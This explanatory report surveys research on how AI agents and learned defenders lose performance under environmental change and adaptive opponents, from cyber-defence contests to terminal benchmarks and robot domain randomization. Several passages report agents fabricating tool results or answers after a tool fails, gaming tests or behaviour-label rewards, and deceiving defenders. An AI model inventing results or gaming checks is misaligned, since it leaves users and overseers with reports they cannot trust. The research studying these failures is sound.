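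The cost of decoys matters because an opponent who can afford enough of them can make most of a good detector's reports wrong. Suppose a detector flags 90% of real launchers and 80% of decoys. With ten of each, about 9 of its 17 detections are real, or 53%. If the opponent adds thirty more decoys, only 9 of 41 are real, or 22%, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia combined several of these changes. Chadwick and colleagues recount that the Serbian troops were better equipped and more steadfast than NATO had expected, and that allied forces had to solve the resulting problems on the spot, in difficult weather and terrain. Serbian missiles and anti-aircraft guns were useful even when they hit nothing, because they kept allied aircraft high, where decoys and camouflage presumably worked better against pilots. An opponent can thus steer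 an agent into unfavourable states just by making the familiar ones dangerous.

Deception also made it hard to know what the attacks had achieved. An article from the US National Defense University's NDU Press (2019) describes a September 1999 assessment that reduced NATO's count to 93 tanks hit, 26 of them catastrophic losses. The Serbian commander had put the number at 13, and many people still believe that figure is closer to the truth. If a learning agent were rewarded for every reported hit, including hits on decoys, it would learn to attack decoys.

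An opponent can interfere with an agent before it is in use. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, predicts that militaries will try to prevent their opponents from collecting real examples, for instance by mixing fake material into their genuine signals traffic. If an agent were trained on recordings of that traffic, its opponent would have partly designed its training distribution.

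### Learned defenders of computer networks

Wars provide few controlled comparisons, but researchers can train both attackers and defenders in a simulated computer network. Many use CAGE Challenge 2, a contest set in a company network of 13 machines. An attacker tries to disrupt an important server. A trained defender looks for intruders, sets up decoys, removes malware and restores machines to a safe state. The contest provided two scripted attackers, one that heads straight for the server and one that works through each part of the network before moving on.

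The winning defender, CardiffUni, had learned a separate policy for each attacker and used a simple rule to choose between them. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) tested it against attackers slowed by a 50% chance of doing nothing on each turn. In the worst case, CardiffUni's score fell by 1,982%, meaning its penalties became about 21 times as large. It had used the policy meant for the direct attacker against the slowed version of the thorough one, even though that attacker was weaker than before and had not tried to deceive it.

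King and colleagues built defenders that treat the network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines. These defenders apply the same learned rules to every machine, so they can work on a network of a different size. In another simulator, they trained one on a single network of 40 machines and tested it on 50 new networks. On a scale where 1 means the attacker compromised nothing, it scored 0.996, compared with about 0.2 for two earlier designs.

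Changing the order in which the software listed the machines altered these defenders' scores by less than 2%, while a version that relied on a fixed order did almost as badly as one that acted at random. In CAGE Challenge 4, where each episode has a new network, King and colleagues' agent finished fifth overall, the highest of any entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) also uses graphs to handle networks of different sizes without retraining, and *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) trains defenders across many network layouts and attackers.

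Besides unfamiliar networks, a defender may face attackers that learn. In *The Art of Digital Deception*, Meijer (2024) trained an attacker to mislead a defender using only its own actions, without access to the defender's internal workings. The defender had done well against scripted attackers, but its ability to protect the server fell by more than 40% against this attacker.

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained attackers against both CardiffUni and KEEP, a graph-based defender by King and colleagues. They gave some attackers new abilities: flooding a machine's services, and a stealthier way to break in that cut the chance of detection from 95% to 10%. The table shows the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server. The scripted attackers scored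 0 against both defenders.

| Trained attacker's abilities | Against CardiffUni | Against KEEP | Against KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ones only | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| With flooding | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0 |
| With stealthier break-ins | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| With both | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0 |

The first row separates two kinds of weakness. CardiffUni lost to an attacker with no new abilities, so it already had a weakness that the scripted attackers had never exploited. KEEP resisted that attacker but failed when the attacker gained new abilities. An unchanged score against scripted attackers would not have revealed either problem.

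Retraining KEEP against the new attackers worked very well and made the defender only slightly worse against the scripted ones. However, Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defenders only against the scripted attackers and the type of attacker each had just been trained against. The defended Go programs also did well at that stage, before Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents against them. Real attackers are improving too. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

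### Why the second mover can still find gaps

Adversarial training improves an agent's worst result against the opponents it practises with. Call that group K. Since K is only part of the set of all possible opponents:

worst score against all opponents ≤ worst score against K

The score against K is therefore an upper limit. A bad score proves that the agent has a weakness, but a good score may only mean that no opponent in K found one.

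An agent can sometimes move first without being at a disadvantage. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two gates each night. If the guard always watches the same gate, an intruder who learns this will use the other one. If the guard tosses a coin, the guard catches the intruder half the time, even if the intruder knows the method. In every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent has a best strategy that it can commit to first without losing anything, provided it plays the strategy perfectly. That strategy may not need any randomness. But Go and network defence are far too large for this strategy to be computed, so trained agents only approximate it, and a second mover can search for the places where the approximation is poor.

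The search for failures favors the opponent, who needs to find only one. If a delivery robot's policy fails in 1,000 equally likely situations and adversarial training removes 990 of them, accidental failures fall by 99%. That is an excellent result if nobody is trying to make the robot fail. But an opponent who can find and reach any of the ten remaining situations can still make it fail whenever they like.

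In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They are somewhat encouraged that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. To find more varied attacks, they propose search methods that need less computing power and training against a whole population of strategies. They also suggest updating the defended program while opponents are still learning to exploit it, so that the opponents no longer have a fixed target.

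All of these opponents practised extensively. The Go opponents played against a copy of the program for as long as their trainers' computing budget allowed, and the trained network attackers could fail thousands of times in simulation without consequences. An enemy in the field may get only a few attempts, and in each it could lose a vehicle or reveal a method. Keeping a policy secret and changing it often should therefore help protect it. That is harder with a product that anyone can buy, or with a drone that an enemy can capture intact. If every drone in a fleet runs the same policy, an opponent can practise on one and use what it learns against all the others.

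## How much do current AI agents lose when their environment changes?

Ordinary software changes are often enough to make an agent fail, even without an opponent. A language-model agent that types commands into a computer may expect a folder to be writable, a program to be installed or a log file to use the normal text format. Task instructions rarely mention such conditions, so the agent may learn that one has changed only when a command fails. In 2026, several research groups tested the effect of such changes by altering part of the environment while keeping the goal the same.

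The basic measure is the adaptation gap, which is the success rate in the original environment minus the success rate in the changed one, in percentage points. An agent that completes 90% of the original tasks and 60% of the changed ones has a gap of 30 points. Some studies instead report the relative loss, which in this example is a third. The choice of measure matters most for weak agents, because an agent that starts at 20% cannot lose more than 20 points.

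### A folder that becomes read-only

A change to an agent's environment is a useful test only if it breaks something the agent relies on and still leaves the task possible. A random change to a computer may do neither, so Singh and colleagues built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), an automated pipeline that looks for changes that do both. The pipeline uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every role.

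Suppose the task is to write a report into a folder called /workspace. AGNI runs an agent on the original task eight times and drops the task if every run fails. It then compares the runs with a reference solution and lists the assumptions behind them, including that the agent can write to /workspace. It proposes changes that would break an assumption. These can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is permitted to do, or how the environment responds to its actions. Making the folder read-only, for example, changes what the agent is permitted to do.

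AGNI makes the change without touching the instructions or the tests that grade the result. It also writes an adapted solution, which here restores write permission before writing the report. It keeps the changed task only if all of these checks succeed:

| Check | In the example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The adapted solution passes the tests | Restoring permission and then writing the report works | Impossible tasks |
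| The original solution fails | Writing straight to the folder gives an error | Changes that make no difference |
| At least one of eight new runs passes | GPT-5.5 succeeds without knowing about the change in advance | Tasks that are solvable only on paper |
| Successful runs show the expected effect | The agent meets the error and acts differently from before | Changes that never come up |
| Every successful run adapts | Each one deals with the read-only folder | Successes that needed no adaptation |
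| No run cheats | No run fakes the report to satisfy the tests | Tests that are easy to fool |

Singh and colleagues applied AGNI to three collections of command-line tasks. This produced 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from the harder Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 also rated how plausible each change was, giving 72% of them 4 or 5 out of 5.

### What seven models lost

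Each model attempted every task five times. The table shows success rates before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
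| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

The average gaps are 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 points, which are relative losses of about 37%, 41% and 29%. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 had similar gaps of 14.3 and 12.4 points, but Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds of its successes and Kimi-2.6 only a sixth.

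Success in the original environment did not reliably predict success in the changed one. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes but more than 12 points lower than both afterwards. GPT-OSS-120B went from about 7 points above Grok-4.20 to 6 points below it.

The size of the gaps depends partly on how Singh and colleagues built the tests. AGNI keeps only changes that break the reference solution, and these may be a small share of the changes an agent meets in practice. The final sets also deliberately mix changes of low, medium and high difficulty. A gap of 30.7 points is therefore not an estimate of what agents lose from typical software updates.

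GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, since AGNI kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once. The changes seem to have been relevant to other models too, even though they target assumptions found in GPT-5.5's own runs. Depending on the model and test set, agents used the changed component in 91% to 99% of runs on changed tasks, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

More reasoning between actions often helped. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and the gap between its success on the original and changed tasks shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 13.1 points on the changed tasks but also 9.2 on the original ones, so its gap fell only from 52.8 to 48.9. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort; at high effort, its success on changed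 tasks fell from 74.7% to 70.8%, and its gap grew from 18.0 to 21.0 points.

### Noticing a change and dealing with it

An agent may fail because it doesn't know what has changed, or because it knows and still can't cope. To separate these, Singh and colleagues added a description of the exact change to the instructions, without advice on what to do about it. They then calculated how much of the gap this recovered:

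recovery = (success when told − success when not told) / adaptation gap

When told about the change from the start, the seven models recovered an average of 71.7% of the success rate they had lost, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1%. For example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed tasks, and 81% of the changed tasks when told about the change would have recovered 21 of the 30 lost percentage points, or 70%.

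The agents' runs suggest that they often notice changes. A GPT-5.5-based analyser read each run step by step and recorded which of four stages the agent reached. An agent "observed" a change if evidence of it appeared on the screen, and "recognized" it if the agent treated that evidence as unexpected. It "diagnosed" the change if it identified the cause well enough to respond, and "revised" its strategy if a new approach got past the obstacle.

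| Stage reached on changed Endless Terminals tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognized changes almost equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to work out the cause and adapt successfully. The last row counts only revisions that worked, so Grok-4.20 may have tried new approaches in other runs and failed. GPT-5.5 also analysed its own runs, which could have biased the results, but a bias large enough to explain a 30-point difference seems unlikely.

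Grok-4.20 repeated what had just failed, like the agent that kept guessing "coat", at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, Grok-4.20 immediately retried again 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Every model succeeded more often when it diagnosed the problem. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64% of the time when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, and 20% when it revised without one. Part of that difference may be because problems that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

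A strong model can question a wrong result and still miss its cause. In one task, the agent had to count the log lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI had saved the logs in a different text encoding, which puts an extra zero byte between letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini questioned the zero counts, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another run, GPT-5.5 also questioned the zero counts, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported that the words were absent.

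### Errors that look like normal results

The log search failed without an error message. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tools Fail* that failures like this are especially hard for agents. In their test, ToolMaze, they gave nine models 400 tasks that required several simulated tools in sequence, such as looking up a price, converting the currency and sending a message. They made a tool fail in one of four ways. An explicit failure returns an error message, while an implicit one returns a normal-looking answer with wrong or impossible content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind can be transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent.

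The table shows the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that did best when nothing failed. For the last column, the instructions warned that tools might fail and described how to respond.

| Failure | Correct response | No warning | General warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Carry on | 77.0% | – |
| Explicit, transient | Try again | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Explicit, permanent | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 27.0% | 39.5% |
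| Implicit, transient | Notice the bad answer and try again | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Implicit, permanent | Notice it, then use another tool or stop | 6.0% | 25.3% |

An agent can recover from an implicit transient failure by calling the same tool once more, yet the unwarned agent succeeded in fewer than 6% of those tasks. Even with the warning, the nine models' average recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for implicit failures than for explicit ones.

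Warning an agent that something might go wrong also helps less than telling it what has gone wrong. Across the four kinds of failure, the warning recovered about 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's loss and 32% of GPT-5.5's. Singh and colleagues recovered about twice as much by describing the exact change, but their tasks were different, so the comparison is rough.

Larger models recovered only slightly better. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success when nothing failed, but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery from failures. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery is a separate skill that scale alone does not produce. Six models from several developers are weak evidence for a trend, because they differ in much more than size.

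Agents can be just as trusting of their instructions. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered one of four sources of information: the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier work or the descriptions of the tools. Each alteration removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something false, which gives twelve kinds of change. Some of these change only what the agent is told about its environment.

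Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after a change although it had completed the original task. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first visible mistake was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later work. Recognition was much more common in Singh and colleagues' experiment, with rates of 80%, but the samples differ. Xu and colleagues read only failures, and the agent should rarely have noticed the problem in those. Also, a false statement in a document produces no error message.

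Subtle changes did more damage than obvious ones. Giving a tool a false description cut the success rate of a model called Hunyuan-3-High by 21 points, while removing a tool cut it by only 5. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a tool with a false description still runs normally. Each group contained only about 20 cases, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

Success rates also leave out the extra text an agent may need to succeed after a change. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more text on average after a change, counting what it read and wrote. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase.

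### Ordinary training can widen the gap

Training an agent on more tasks makes it more capable but may not help it adapt. Singh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with reinforcement learning on tasks from Endless Terminals. They used two methods. GRPO rewards only success, while ECHO also trains the model to predict the output of its commands. Some versions of the model got half of their 8,000 training tasks from AGNI. In "paired" training, the two halves contained original and changed versions of the same tasks. In "unpaired" training, each half contained different tasks.

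| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap (points) | Changed ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half changed, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, half changed, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| As above, with a stated purpose for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

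Ordinary training widened the gap from 29.2 points to more than 42 with either method. After ordinary GRPO training, the model's success rate on changed tasks was still about a fifth of its rate on original ones (last column), so the gap grew because both rates rose in proportion. ECHO nearly doubled that share, which suggests that learning to predict the environment's responses helps an agent notice when they are different, though Singh and colleagues did not test that explanation.

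Training on changed tasks helped more than ordinary GRPO training by every measure and barely reduced performance on the original tasks. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also improved, from 24.6% to 35.5% on changed tasks. The benefit was small on TB-Lite, where Qwen3-8B's success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0% at best. AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so the experiment does not show how well the training prepares an agent for changes from another source.

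In the last row of the table, the agent had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Singh and colleagues then gave small extra rewards for useful patterns of behaviour. One version rewarded new fixes that followed a failure and a diagnosis. With this reward, agents labelled actions as diagnosing or revising soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but their success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The share of their commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%. Two other versions changed behaviour just as visibly but raised success by less than one percentage point.

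The kind of training also affects how an agent fails. In a setting they call OpenAgent, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an older small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 simulated tools. One copy learned by imitating recorded successful runs, and the other by reinforcement learning. The researchers then changed the tools, the users' questions, the tools' replies or the whole subject area.

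The copy trained by imitation relied heavily on tool names. It kept calling a familiar tool even after Lv and colleagues rewrote the tool's description to forbid its use. When a tool's output marked it as obsolete and listed a replacement, this copy often made up a successful result and continued with its original plan. The copy trained by reinforcement usually switched to the replacement. Both copies did badly when they had to use the tools in the reverse of the order they had learned.

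Neither copy learned to give up when an essential tool failed and there was no alternative. The imitating copy answered as though the tool had worked. The other copy often noted that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Its training rewarded correct answers but never refusals, so it had no incentive to learn to stop.

Lv and colleagues fixed much of this in the imitating copy by drawing 30% of its training data from runs with disturbances and good responses to them.

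| Test | Ordinary imitation | With disturbances in training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tool with a description that forbids its use | Accuracy down 50.4 points | Down 4.1 points |
| Tool that redirects the agent to a replacement | Down 45.3 points | Down 5.3 points |
| Tools needed in the reverse order | Down 28.0 points | Down 9.8 points |
| Essential tool broken, no alternative | Refused 0.2% of the time | Refused 99.6% of the time |

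The improvement was often limited to the kind of disturbance practiced. Practicing only with unexpected replies nearly removed the loss on redirected tools, but the model still refused only 1.7% of impossible tasks. Practicing only with impossible tasks raised refusals to 99.2% but left large losses on other tests. Practice with renamed and reworded tools was an exception, as it also helped when the order was reversed. Several tests used the same general kinds of disturbance as the training, so these results are probably close to the best case.

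### How the losses compare

All four tests found losses in nearly every model, but of very different sizes:

| Test | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AGNI | One condition in a command-line environment | Seven models lose 29% to 41% of their successes on average |
| AgentPerturb | One source of information | Ten models lose 22% of their score on professional tasks and 26% on software tasks |
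| ToolMaze | A tool's response | GPT-5.5 falls from 70.0% to 31.2%, a loss of 55% |
| OpenAgent | Tools, questions, replies or subject area | The imitating copy loses 28 to 50 points on three of the hardest tests |

GPT-5.5 was tested in two of them, AGNI and ToolMaze. It lost between 10% and 23% of its successes in AGNI, less than half its loss in ToolMaze. One likely reason is that half of ToolMaze's failures produce no error message, while many of AGNI's changes do. The size of the loss seems to depend at least as much on the kind of change as on the model.

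Robustness in one test is also a weak predictor of robustness in another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap of the seven models on Endless Terminals, 15.1 points. On AgentPerturb's professional tasks, it started with the highest score of the ten models, 88.0, and fell to 47.0, the largest relative loss. Singh and colleagues ran it without extended reasoning, while Xu and colleagues used the maximum. But within Xu and colleagues' own study, the ten models' rankings on the two sets of tasks were also almost unrelated. A company therefore has to test an agent on the company's own systems to learn how it will cope with changes to them.

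Their results on general capability suggest the same pattern. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but the overall relationship between capability and loss was too weak to be statistically significant. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% on the professional tasks and 12.6% on the software tasks. Its software score fell from 34.0 to 29.7, but there were only 25 original tasks, so one more or one fewer success would have changed the starting score by 4 points.

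The researchers chose all of these changes and mostly introduced them one at a time. Every AGNI task remains solvable, so an agent loses nothing by never giving up. Real work sometimes requires stopping, and some tasks in ToolMaze and OpenAgent reward it. Real systems also accumulate changes. In *Δτ-Bench*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) put agents through six successive versions of a large collection of tools, in which some tools merged, split or disappeared. The best agent, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex software, completed 42.3% of the tasks. This success rate does not show how many of the failures the changes caused.

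### Do the newest models lose less?

The newest models in these experiments appear in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, a November study by Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) of agents that keep notes from one task to the next. The researchers gave 20 models series of 16 to 32 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as a cinema booking system. Up to three times in a series, they changed something between tasks, such as a rule, location or permission, without telling the agents. The table compares each model's average score over all tasks with its score on the first task that a change affected.

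| Model | All tasks | First affected task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.2 | 30.3 | 35.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5 | 42.1 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 28.2 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 81.1 | 50.4 | 30.8 |

GPT-6 Astra scored more than 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 in both columns, so the difference between the columns hardly changed. That difference is not a true adaptation gap, because the affected tasks are not the same as the others and may be harder for other reasons. Still, newer models succeed more often after a change, though they continue to lose a large part of their normal performance. Results were similar for robot tasks in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), where GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini-4-Argon all lost points because of poor camera images.

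Much of the loss was temporary. Huang and colleagues measured the benefit of notes by comparing each agent's score with that of the same model working without them. A change in where things were or how they were connected initially cut this benefit by 36 points, but it had returned to its old level by the fourth affected task. A change in which tools could do a job caused about the same initial drop, and the benefit was still 8.7 points below its old level at the fourth task.

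Agents were slower to correct their notes. After the first affected task, even Gemini-4-Argon had recorded only 38% of the new information it needed, and GPT-6 Astra only 29%. When an agent had known the old facts, its notes contained 21% of the replacements after one task and 65% after four. Agents kept about 90% of the information that was still correct. An agent can therefore complete a task after a change but leave the outdated fact in its notes, where it may mislead the agent again on a later task.

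## Does training in varied environments prepare an agent for new ones?

Training on changed tasks helped the small language models in AGNI and OpenAgent, but mostly with the kinds of change they had trained on. Roboticists have sought broader gains from varied training since about 2017, usually through domain randomization. They train an agent in many randomly varied versions of an environment so that the real one is more likely to fall within the range it trained on.

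### Training on random versions of a simulator

The basic algorithm is short:

1. Choose which parameters to vary, such as friction, mass or camera position, and set a range for each.
2. Draw a random value for every parameter. Together, the values define one environment.
3. Let the agent practise in that environment and update its policy.
4. Return to step 2 until training ends.

If λ stands for the drawn values and ν for the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

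max over π of [ average over λ from ν of J(π, P_λ) ]

Training that maximizes average performance across varied environments prepares an agent for the mixture its designers chose, but the agent may still do very badly in the worst of them. A robust Markov decision process instead maximizes performance in the worst case.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey by He and Xu (2026), describes an early success from 2017. Researchers trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

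*GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a simulated drone that has to balance a pole. One was trained with fixed physics. For the other, the software rescaled the mass, inertia and motor response times by up to 10% every ten episodes. The second policy earned less reward during training (398 against 428) but averaged more over 1,000 episodes with randomized physics (643 against 440). The test was also simulated and varied the physics much as training had, so it provides little evidence about conditions outside those ranges.

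### Letting performance set the ranges

The ranges of randomized training conditions leave out the real environment if they are too narrow, and can keep an agent from ever succeeding early in training if they are too wide. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the ranges as the agent improves.

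ADR starts with a single environment, calibrated to the real robot, so each parameter's lower and upper limits are equal. From time to time, the software fixes one randomly chosen parameter at one of its limits, draws the others as usual, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them and moves the limit outwards by a small step if the average is good, moves it back if the average is poor, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

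Other methods search for environments that are hard for the agent. He and Xu describe one that concentrates on the simulators where the policy does worst, and another that trains an adversary to push the robot off balance. But choosing environments by low scores favors impossible ones, because they score lowest, and the agent learns nothing from them. Choosing by regret, as in the training for the cheese game, avoids this problem if the regret estimates are accurate.

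### The Rubik's cube hand

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI first tested ADR on an easier task. A robot hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. They trained every policy in simulation and gave each one ten trials on the real hand.

| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
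| ADR, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, much longer and at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated test used the hand-picked ranges, which favoured the first policy, and its results gave almost no indication of the fivefold difference on the real hand.

For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the hand only had to carry them out. A full scramble took 43 moves, counting both turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. The best ADR policy averaged 26.8 moves. It got at least halfway in six of ten trials and finished in two. The policy with manually chosen ranges averaged 1.8 moves. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When cameras measured the angles instead, the hand finished none of ten trials. Training had used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

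In *FINGR*, the most direct successor, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a hand on 435 successful turns that people had performed by controlling the real robot remotely. The hand completed 99% of 300 test turns and solved ten out of ten cubes, in an average of 137 seconds. However, these were simpler 2×2×2 cubes with coded markers, and the robot could put them down on a table to change its grip. The result shows that a robot hand can now become reliable at a task like this without thousands of years of randomized simulation, but the tasks differ too much to show which kind of training is better.

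Randomization is still common elsewhere, partly because simulators are much faster. He and Xu report that by 2022 a four-legged robot could learn to walk on rough ground in about twenty minutes of training in simulation, and the policy then worked on the real robot. Language models can now choose the ranges of randomization, and in one system, DrEureka, their choices worked as well as those of human experts.

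### Why variety can help outside the ranges

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reported that the robot hand could handle situations it had never encountered in training, such as being prodded with a stuffed giraffe. Akkaya and colleagues also tied some of its fingers together and put a rubber glove on it. The hand still completed several turns and flips under each disturbance, but they did not measure how often it failed.

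The researchers think the policy learned to work out what environment it was in from experience. It had a memory, and training included far too many environments for it to store a separate solution to each. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Flips slowed again when the researchers erased the memory or suddenly changed the physics. They also trained a small network to read the policy's memory and guess whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its guesses started near chance and were over 80% correct within ten seconds. Guesses about the cube's mass stayed between 50% and 60% correct, perhaps because mass matters less for this task.

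Memory also helped the agents that guessed clothing labels and chose between two doors, and in some control problems it is essential. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes sets of systems that no memoryless linear controller can stabilize, but a controller with a short memory can.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how much an agent with memory can lose. As in Ghosh and colleagues' model, each run begins with a hidden draw, here from M simulators, one of which matches the real world. The agent runs for H steps, and D limits the average time it needs to get from any state to any other. Compared with the best policy for the real world, the ideal product of domain randomization loses at most a constant times:

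D √(M³ H log(MH))

Ignoring the logarithm, a run 100 times as long raises this limit on total loss only tenfold, so the limit per step falls to a tenth. The agent needs time to find out where it is, but that time matters less the longer it works there.

### Why variety can fail

Under the same formula, more variety in training raises the upper limit on the loss. Adding a parameter with four settings multiplies M by 4 and the limit by about 8. The real loss may be far smaller, but the higher limit is a reason not to randomize everything. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies an alternative, which uses existing recordings from the real system to concentrate training on plausible values.

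The proof also assumes that the real world matches one of the simulators and that every mistake can be reversed. The second assumption fails when a hand drops the cube, because the hand cannot pick it up and continue experimenting.

Designers vary only the factors they think of, and a software error can keep even those fixed. The software behind *Aero Hand Open* (2026), a robot hand that turns a cube, drew random values for the cube's friction and mass but then overwrote them, so all the training used one friction value and a mass of 69.2 grams. The paper reports the error and claims no robustness to either factor, but a less careful team could easily have listed both as randomized.

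A simulator can also have the wrong structure, which no choice of parameter values can fix. He and Xu cite a four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomizing the simulated physics was not enough. Its designers first had to improve their model of the motors, then randomize what remained uncertain.

Finally, one policy for all conditions may be overcautious. Suppose a robot can safely walk at 2 m/s on dry floors but only 0.5 m/s on ice, and covers no distance if it falls. If it can't tell the floors apart and 80% of its training is on ice, walking fast averages 0.4 m/s and walking slowly averages 0.5 m/s. It will learn to walk slowly everywhere, at a quarter of its safe speed on dry floors. If only half of its training is on ice, walking fast averages 1 m/s, so it will learn to walk fast and fall whenever it meets ice. A robot with memory could test its grip with the first step and avoid both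 problems.

### Disturbed tools for language-model agents

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the robotics method to language models that call software tools. They took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks and disturbed them in 22 ways, linking each to a reported software fault or a published study. Not every disturbance fits every task, so this produced 3,522 disturbed tests, or 3,721 with the originals. They ran these on 21 models, mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's older o4-mini.

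| Part of the decision process | Kinds | Example | Typical loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | The user's request contains typing errors | Under 5 |
| Action | 6 | Two tools have the same name | 10 to 20 |
| Reward | 6 | A tool's name suggests that it is cheap, but its description lists a higher cost | About 40 |
| Transition | 6 | The first tool call times out | About 30 |

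The small loss in the first row was measured only for typing errors and rewordings. Zhou and colleagues place misleading names and descriptions under "reward" because cost and speed affect which tool is the best choice. But an agent reads names and descriptions as text, so many of the misleading ones would probably be changes in observation under Wibowo and colleagues' scheme. The results therefore do not show that agents cope well with bad observations in general.

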